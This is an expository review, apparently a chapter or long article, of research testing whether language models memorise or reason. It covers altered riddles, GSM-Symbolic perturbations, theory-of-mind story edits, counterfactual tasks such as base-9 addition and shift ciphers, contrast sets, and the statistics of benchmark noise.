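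Fascendini and colleagues gave each of nine models every riddle ten times, each time in a separate conversation, and asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. Sonnet accepted some unintended answers that also solved the problem. The nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The researchers also gave each of 100 adults three riddles of each kind, and the adults scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

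The researchers then tested how well the models remembered the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The table shows the percentage of riddles each model completed almost exactly, next to its accuracy on both kinds of riddle.

| Model | Completed almost exactly | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
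| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

Models that remembered more riddles did better on the original versions. This is weak evidence that they were recalling the answers, since a stronger model may both remember more text and solve more riddles. A second analysis, which adjusts for overall differences between models and between riddles, is more convincing, and in it remembering a riddle seems to help a model with the original but hurt it on the altered version. When a model remembered a riddle better by one standard deviation, its odds of solving the original were 43% higher and its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower.

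Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but its accuracy fell by only ten points on the altered versions, while Opus's fell by 63. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still detect that the question has changed. The average of 50.7% hides this difference, so it is a poor basis for claims about what language models in general can or can't do.

Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% involved some kind of trick interpretation. The models may have been repeating the old answers, or they may have learned that questions of this sort call for a trick without remembering the particular riddles. Retelling riddles with the trick left in could separate these explanations. Jiang, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) did this in *BRAINTEASER*, where the cowboy riddle became one about a pilot whose plane is called Tuesday. A model that solves the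 original but not the retold riddle has probably remembered the answer. One that solves both but fails when there is no trick has learned how such riddles work and applies the method too widely. *The Riddle Riddle* has no retold riddles, so its scores alone don't show which of these happened.

The test has other limits:

- **Reasoning mode.** No model used one. Opper's car-wash results suggest that this can matter a great deal for some models, though not for all.
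- **Wording.** Nine of the 30 altered riddles end with "How is this possible?" or something similar. One says that you have ten peaches, that three are taken away and that you now have seven, then asks how that is possible. Nobody would normally ask this, so it is reasonable to suspect a trick. Fascendini and colleagues give no separate score for these nine.
- **Answer key.** One altered riddle asks when Christmas ends, and the key accepts only 25 December. People who count twelve days of Christmas would disagree.

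People read the same hints and mostly ignored them, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. But each person saw both kinds of riddle in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, an advantage the models lacked because they saw every riddle alone. The researchers also discarded people's answers to riddles they already knew (there were only eight), so the 80.5% score comes from people who mostly had no old answer to recall. It shows that the altered riddles are fairly easy, but not how well people do on an altered version of a riddle they know by heart.

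### Phantom Recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one, a man has to measure out four litres to escape, but one of his jugs already holds exactly four litres, so he doesn't need to pour anything. According to three human judges, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

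Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that the models were close to perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better than the models on the variants. They give no figures for either claim, so readers can't tell how much of o3's 40% failure rate is due to the edits.

Some answers in the key are also doubtful. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The key gives zero, because all the ants go clockwise. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. This interpretation was explicit in one of the three answers. It's a sensible way to read a sentence that makes little sense as written, but it also restores the original puzzle.

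Another variant shows recall more clearly, even though its answer key is no better. A condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires, a room with armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the classic riddle the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. The variant's answer key lists the room with the fires as safest, apparently because the fires are in a fireplace. All three models chose the lions and explained that lions can't survive three days without food. They would have had little reason to make this false claim if they hadn't seen the original riddle. A model's explanation can therefore be good evidence of recall even when the key is doubtful.

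The researchers also tried to prevent the errors with a longer prompt, in which they told models to read the problem twice, use no memorised solutions, and assume nothing unstated. Five open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points, and the commercial models gained about ten. If the models could already solve the changed puzzles and only needed a warning, the gains would probably have been larger. But this was only one prompt, and the open models tested were small versions such as Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

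### Puzzles altered by a program

People who edit puzzles by hand may choose changes that fool a model, or write unclear ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided both problems by having a program make the changes. Their puzzles take place on an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight". The solver must work out whether each of them is a knight or a knave.

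Jacob's statement implies that Oliver is a knight. If Jacob is a knight, his statement is true, so Oliver is also a knight. If Jacob is a knave, his statement is false, so the two differ, and Oliver is again a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth when he says Jacob is a knave. If the program changes the last word of Oliver's statement from "knave" to "knight", the same reasoning shows that both men are knights.

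The program makes random changes and keeps one only if the new puzzle has exactly one solution and it differs from the old one. No model's answers play any part in this. Xie and colleagues also knew what their models had studied, because they trained two of them, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. They then calculated a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

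Here consistency is the share of puzzles the model solved originally that it also solves after they are changed. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles, and 50 of those 80 after they are changed, its score is 0.8 × (1 − 50/80), or 30%. Careless mistakes also raise this score, so comparing puzzles from the training set with new ones is more informative. The scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching about 50% for puzzles with eight people.

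The models did worst when the puzzle reversed the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, with accuracy falling to almost zero. Blind guessing on a three-person puzzle would be right one time in eight, so a score near zero suggests that the models were still applying the usual roles.

The same models that seemed to memorise instead of reasoning also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles at first, but it solved 52% of new ones after training on 10,000 puzzles with only the answers given. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its memorisation score rose, but of the puzzles it solved, it failed a smaller share after they were changed.

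Those two trends are compatible. Suppose a model first solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and fails altered versions of 15 of them. Later it solves 90 and fails altered versions of 45. Its memorisation score has risen from 15% to 45%, but its failure rate on altered versions of solved puzzles has fallen from 75% to 50%. A model can memorise many answers while also learning a method that works on new puzzles. Failing an altered version of a remembered puzzle shows that the model relied on memory for that puzzle, but not that it lacks a more general method.

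The type of training also makes a difference. *Logic-RL* (2025) compared two ways of training a model on the same kind of puzzle. When the model was trained on a selection of correct worked answers, its memorisation score rose quickly, but its accuracy on new puzzles rose only slightly. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own solutions and gets a reward for correct ones, improved its performance on new puzzles more. Results from models trained mainly by imitation may therefore not carry over to later reasoning models.

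### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. To answer "the basket", the child must keep Sally's belief separate from the facts. The ability to reason about other people's beliefs and wishes is called *theory of mind*.

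In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve theory-of-mind tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded by editing Kosinski's stories. In one of them, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe the label. Each of Ullman's edits takes away her reason to believe it. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 would complete "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate".

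| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

The model was wrong almost every time. A wrong answer had to match the original one, since there were only two likely completions, but a model choosing between them at random would have been right about half the time. GPT-3.5 also failed an edited story in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark later moves it to a box. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, it assigned 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned from many similar stories that people look where the object isn't.

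Two details weaken the evidence. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so neither likely completion is right. The results also depended on the exact prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 preferred "popcorn" (58%) when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. An accidental extra space in the story changed its preference to "chocolate".

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. Suppose a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody should call this a success rate of over 99%, because a machine that had learned to multiply could do the longer one too. The comparison works if the edited stories require only the ability that the originals test. If they also require something else, that may be the cause of a failure.

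Ullman allows for this, and writes that some failures may reflect poor understanding of the scene rather than of minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested a similar idea by adding to the stories the inferences that people make without being told, such as that Sam recognises what is inside a transparent bag. It reports that the additions improved the models' scores significantly, so a failure on Ullman's edited story may not mean that the ability is absent.

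This reply is convincing for transparent bags and glass boxes. It is less convincing for the friend's warning, where the story says that Sam believes her friend and the model doesn't need to know what things look like. It also leaves open whether a model that needs such help understands the character's point of view. People rarely spell these inferences out in ordinary conversation.

Kosinski's 2024 version of the study tried to rule out memorised stories. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. New stories prevent a model from recalling the exact text, but it may still recognise the plot. Ullman's edits test for that by keeping the plot and changing what the character knows.

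More recent models do better on edited stories. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles, because the originals had been online for years and might have been in the training data. They tested reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude, and also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. The reasoning models handled edits and changes to the prompt better.

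De Haan and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that reasoning helps these models reach the right answer more reliably, not that the models have a new kind of theory of mind. They rely partly on earlier research, which found that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach some of the time. If they are right, at least some of the earlier failures happened because models used an ability unreliably. Their comparison is rough, however, because the companies' systems offer different settings and some hide most of the model's reasoning.

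By November 2026, researchers were asking how models solve the standard task rather than whether they can. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reports that models combine several reusable parts, including a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, such as the one between Sally's belief and the marble's real location. The models apparently solve the task without a subsystem specialised for reasoning about minds. People are usually thought to have one, because brain scans consistently link such reasoning to two particular regions.

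A model that used a general mechanism of this kind, rather than a memorised story, could still fail edited versions. When the bag is transparent, the model also has to work out that Sam's belief matches the facts. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* cites a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which adults also sometimes failed altered versions, and concludes that it is still unsettled what distinguishes models from people on these tests.

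## Rewordings and rare versions of the same problem

Removing the trick from a riddle changes the problem, so a model that repeats the old answer is wrong. Other tests change a problem's names, numbers, wording or format but keep the same solution method. A model that can apply the method should score about equally on every version. A lower score on the new versions may mean that the model memorised the originals. It may also be due to chance, or the new versions may be unintentionally harder.

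### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It appeared in 2021, so later models may have trained on its questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers a program could replace. In one original question, somebody has 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and the task is to find the number of balls, which is 14. The program made 50 new versions of each question, or 5,000 in all.

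The table gives the accuracy of six of the 25 models, in percent. The last column is for questions with an extra, irrelevant clause.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
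| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

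### Telling a real drop from noise

Some of this variation is unavoidable with only 100 questions. If a model has probability *p* of answering each item correctly, its score on *n* items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far a measured score tends to lie from the model's true rate. To compare scores from two separate samples, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. For a fall from 90% to 86%, this gives:

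- **100 items in each sample:** √(0.90 × 0.10/100 + 0.86 × 0.14/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points.
- **2,000 items in each sample:** about 1.0 point.

Researchers usually treat a difference as real only when it is at least about two standard errors. A four-point drop could easily be due to chance on a test with 100 items, but that is unlikely with 2,000.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to the GSM-Symbolic results. They note that people also make slips when the numbers in a problem change, so some variation is not evidence that a model lacks understanding. The variation was also smaller than the simple formula predicts. For a model that is right 79.1% of the time, scores on sets of 100 problems should have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, but the standard deviation of Gemma2-9B's scores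 was 3.0. This is probably because all 50 sets use the same 100 templates, so every set has the same mix of easy and hard problems.

When Ivanova and colleagues tested the 25 models one at a time, only three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of these four results depend on scores that look like copying errors. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same 25.6% on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It also gives both versions of Llama3-8b the same 74.6%.

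Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most models, but they treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact in their significance test. In a later version of their paper, they concede that the drops are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

Testers can learn more from the same number of items by comparing each item with its own new version. With separate samples, one may contain more hard problems by chance. Pairing removes much of this variation, because only the items on which the model's result changes affect the comparison. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 86 of the new versions, with five items going from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The standard error of the difference is then √(6 − 4²/100)/100, or 2.4 points. Separate samples would need about 360 items each to give the same precision. The four-point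 fall is still less than two standard errors, so the tester would need more items even with pairing. If 12 items had gone from right to wrong and eight the other way, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and pairing would have added almost no precision.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results item by item, or "pairing" them. Averaging several answers to each item also reduces noise, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points when answers are also averaged.

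A model that misunderstands one version of the toy problem will probably misunderstand the rest, so fifty versions provide less evidence than fifty independent problems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. According to *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual formulas themselves tend to understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred items.

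Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for the shared templates. Even without a correction for testing 20 models at once, only eight showed a significant change. The new questions also tend to use larger numbers. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original total of 62. Accounting for the size of the numbers left the change no longer significant for four of the eight models.

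The remaining drops had no single cause. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that it had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drops in two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, except patterns learned in training. All 20 models have under 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The score of o1-preview, the strongest model in the original study, fell by 3.3 points. That is about 1.7 times the standard error of its score on the 100 original problems, so the drop could still be chance.

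### Irrelevant clauses

The drops in the last column of the table are much too large to be noise. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on such questions.

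The models may have treated the small kiwis as relevant because people usually mention only details that matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those the drop was between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from zero. One rejected clause stated that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which changes the score.

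The filter was inconsistent. In a question about a later total, it kept a remark that Luis took three unpaid days off in February, but it rejected a remark that bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season. Both remarks describe an earlier period and don't affect the answer. An overly strict filter may remove fair questions that models get wrong. However, Claude Opus kept 36% of the clauses while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the drop on Opus's selection was also indistinguishable from zero. The result is good evidence that these three models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, though 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points.

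Some of the errors in the original study were on unambiguous questions. One question gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% cheaper last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is $291. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) added neutral filler sentences to questions to test whether any extra sentence distracts a model. Filler without digits caused no measurable drop in accuracy, so the added length wasn't the problem. When the model wrote out its reasoning, filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by about five points. The irrelevant clauses, whose numbers seemed to belong in the calculation, lowered it roughly twice as much.

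This kind of distraction has become less common. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 source problems in several ways. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one of the models it tested, GPT-4o-mini, and the stronger models handled most format changes and paraphrases well.

### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a single, even simpler problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters each of her brothers has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with different small numbers of siblings and ran each version at least 30 times for every combination of model and prompt.

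Most models without a reasoning mode were right less than 40% of the time, and many were never right. The best were GPT-4o at 59%, Claude 3 Opus at 51% and GPT-4 at 48%, but these are averages, and accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem. In one test with 60 runs per version, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another, a gap too large to be due to chance. A model that could work out the family relationships would be right on both. But the versions differ in word order as well as numbers. One says "3 brothers and she also has 6 sisters", while another puts the sisters first, so we can't tell which change caused the difference in accuracy.

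To find out which step failed, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and asked easier questions about it: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total (again M + 1). Models that had nearly always failed the original problem did well on all three. They could evidently read the numbers, do the addition and count Alice as a girl, but they couldn't reliably combine these steps when the question was about her brother.

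The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly every version, including one in which Bob replaced Alice, but it did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected that the published problem had been in its training data. To test whether this could cause such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem. It too learned the published form but failed the version with both children. Leaked questions could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

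To test reasoning models, the researchers used versions less likely to have leaked, such as one about male and female friends. The table compares accuracy on that problem with accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths contest for American high-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 52.9 |
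| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 0.3 |

The reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones, but their scores still varied a lot between versions of the problem. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview were the exceptions, averaging above 70% on three such problems with only small differences between versions. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong fluctuations, but the results don't show this. Nezhurina and colleagues say they can't rule out that the questions had leaked to these closed models.

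Repeated runs measure precisely how a model does on one wording, but not how it would do on others. Nezhurina and colleagues name the lack of variety in their wordings as the main limitation of their work. Their study shows that a model can score highly on a maths contest and still fail an easy problem about a family, but it can't show how often such failures occur among easy problems in general.

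### Which rewordings matter

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested many kinds of rewording on six language tasks. GPT-4o made about 100 edits for each kind of change on each task, and people checked them. The score is the percentage of items on which a model's result changes, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If five items out of 100 change in each direction, accuracy stays the same but the score is 10. A model that answers inconsistently from run to run will score above zero even without any edits, so a small score is little evidence that rewording affected the model.

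The table shows average scores for some of the changes on four tasks: solving GSM8K problems, following instructions, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and finding names in a text. The averages for the first two tasks cover five large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The averages for the other two also include three older, smaller models.

| Change | Maths | Instructions | Pronouns | Names |
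|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error | 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Active to passive | 2.6 | 9.8 | 26.2 | 7.7 |
| Casual style | 4.0 | 11.0 | 15.8 | 8.8 |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 3.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Names and objects from other regions | 4.0 | 10.8 | 8.2 | 25.8 |
| Negation | 12.8 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 7.4 |

The effect of a change depends heavily on the task. Unfamiliar names had the largest effect on the task of finding names, but mostly by making them easier to find. Negation had the largest effect on maths and instructions, including for GPT-5, which had scores of 7 on maths and 23 on instructions. Larger models didn't handle negation much better. Between the smallest and largest versions of Llama 3.1, the maths score for spelling errors fell from 10 to 2, but the score for negation fell only from 22 to 18.

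Negation, however, can change the meaning of a question as well as its wording. Replacing "afraid" with "not unafraid" roughly keeps the meaning, but adding "not" often reverses it, and in the maths and instruction tasks some of these edits changed the correct answer. The high scores may therefore show that models failed to notice new facts, rather than that they are sensitive to phrasing. For those two tasks, only Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether the expected answer had changed, so mistakes in the answer key may also have contributed.

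Heavier damage to the text can lower accuracy even when the meaning survives. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 90% to 70%, even though the model wrote out its reasoning. *FLUKE*'s spelling edits were deliberately minimal and had almost no effect on the same task.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote AIME problems in 13 ways, some of which scramble the text or encode it visually. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also fell substantially for open models, some of which dropped to zero on the scrambled or encoded versions. Accuracy held up fairly well for all the models when only the meaning-bearing words changed. A model has to decode a scrambled problem before it can solve it, so failing such a version is weak evidence that it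 can't do the maths.

### Common and rare versions of a task

A rewording can also turn a familiar task into an unfamiliar one. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted from this that models would do better on tasks that are common in such text, and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood.

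One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The decoding method is the same for any shift, moving each letter back by that number, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12 because people use it to hide things like spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A slip in counting letters would normally produce gibberish rather than fluent English, so the model seems to have written a plausible sentence instead of decoding the letters.

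Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare form. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Even on the same task, GPT-4 did better when the answer was a likely sentence. It decoded 51% of cipher messages with likely answers and 13% of those with unlikely ones.

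McCoy and colleagues chose tasks where they expected errors, because they couldn't compare error rates without errors. The percentages therefore don't show how often GPT-4 fails in ordinary use. The comparison between versions is still informative because both require the same steps.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called such variants counterfactual tasks because they change an assumption that usually holds. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To find 75 + 48, we add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 134. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 123.

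Wu and colleagues also checked whether each model understood the base by asking it which number comes next. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) summarises their finding: performance dropped consistently and substantially on counterfactual tasks, even though the models understood the instructions. A simple misunderstanding therefore probably didn't cause the drop. But knowing that 8 is followed by 9 in base ten and by 10 in base nine is much easier than carrying correctly.

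### Rare versions are harder for people too

Most people would also add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, because they have practised only in base 10. But we wouldn't conclude that they can't add. A model's lower accuracy in base 9 may therefore reflect a lack of practice, which is compatible with having a general method.

The reply works less well when both versions are about equally unfamiliar to people. Few people have practised adding in base 8 or base 9, but base 8 is more common in text about computers. Wu and colleagues chose their bases partly for this reason. Bases 8 and 16 are relatively common, 9 and 11 are rare, and all four are close enough to ten to limit differences in difficulty. Similarly, someone decoding a message with a printed alphabet would find a shift of 12 no harder than one of 13. If a model does much worse on the rarer of two such versions, its training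 data explain the gap better than the difficulty of the task does.

A rare version may also require an extra skill. Some researchers tested models on analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" becomes "i j k m". Models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and critics concluded that the models could solve only analogies resembling their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that the failures show a problem with counting rather than with analogies, because the shuffled version also requires finding exact positions in an unfamiliar list and language models are bad at counting. This objection applies only partly to shift ciphers, since both the common and the rare shift require counting unless the model has memorised the letter pairs for the common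 one.

More recent models also help separate these explanations, because they can take longer over an unfamiliar task. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview. It did about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. Since it scored close to 100% on some tasks, they made two of them harder. When sorting words that all began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When decoding a cipher, it again did better with a shift of 13 than with 12, but only when the decoded text was not a very likely sentence. The likelihood of the answer also still affected accuracy, which on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

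The researchers also counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that o1 produced while reasoning. It formed ordinary acronyms correctly 100% of the time and acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. A person would probably also need longer for those, and nobody would conclude that the person didn't know how to form an acronym.

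## Matched pairs that differ in one decisive fact

A model's answer to a question should stay the same if only the wording changes, but it should change if the fact that decides the answer changes. Two items that differ only in that fact form a *minimal pair*. Researchers use these pairs because a model can get an adversarial item right for more than one reason.

A model may answer "drive" to the car-wash question because it inferred that the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose whichever option seems safest. In the second case, it would also answer "drive" if the person were going there to buy a gift card.

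*BrainBench* (2026) scores 100 brainteasers one at a time, and models averaged 40% on those with a hidden physical constraint, such as an object that has to travel with the person. The wrong answers show that models often miss such constraints, but the right answers are more ambiguous because a model could answer correctly without noticing the constraint.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists have long compared words that differ in a single sound, and the Winograd schemas swap a single word. In 2020 two papers turned this kind of comparison into a general method for testing language systems.

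In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took ten existing test sets and had researchers who knew them well edit some of the items by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. One item pairs the question "Should uniforms be worn at school" with the argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions, and the correct answer is "against". Changing "worn" to "banned" makes the correct answer "for". An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. The editors worked without seeing a model's answers, so that they wouldn't just collect items that one particular model got wrong.

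The table gives results for four of the ten tasks, in percent. Each task had its own model.

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

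The researchers also tested themselves on four of the tasks, with different people answering and editing. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so extra difficulty explains little of the models' drop.

In the last task, a parser has to work out that "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser's accuracy was 64.7% on one version and 46.0% on the other, so if the results were independent, it would get both right about 30% of the time. It got both right only 17.3% of the time, so being right on one version made it less likely to be right on the other. This happens when a parser makes the same choice whatever comes after "with", which can still produce a respectable score on single items. Gardner and colleagues reach the same diagnosis.

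*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method adapted from software testing. It often checks only whether the output responds correctly to an edit, which requires no answer key. For a system that rates the mood of tweets to airlines, changing the name of a city shouldn't change the rating, and adding "You are lame" shouldn't make it more positive. Google's commercial system failed the first test 20.8% of the time and the second 34.6%. A system that gave every tweet the same rating would pass both, so CheckList also includes simple sentences with known answers, such as "I didn't love the food". Google's system failed 76.4% of the negation tests.

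Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can show that a model makes mistakes on inputs close to a particular item, but not that it would handle every other edit of that item, since nobody can write them all.

### How distance and the constraint combine

Li and colleagues applied paired testing to constraints that a question never states, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. They began with seven open models, which they ran themselves so that they could read off the probability of each answer. Their score is

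s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

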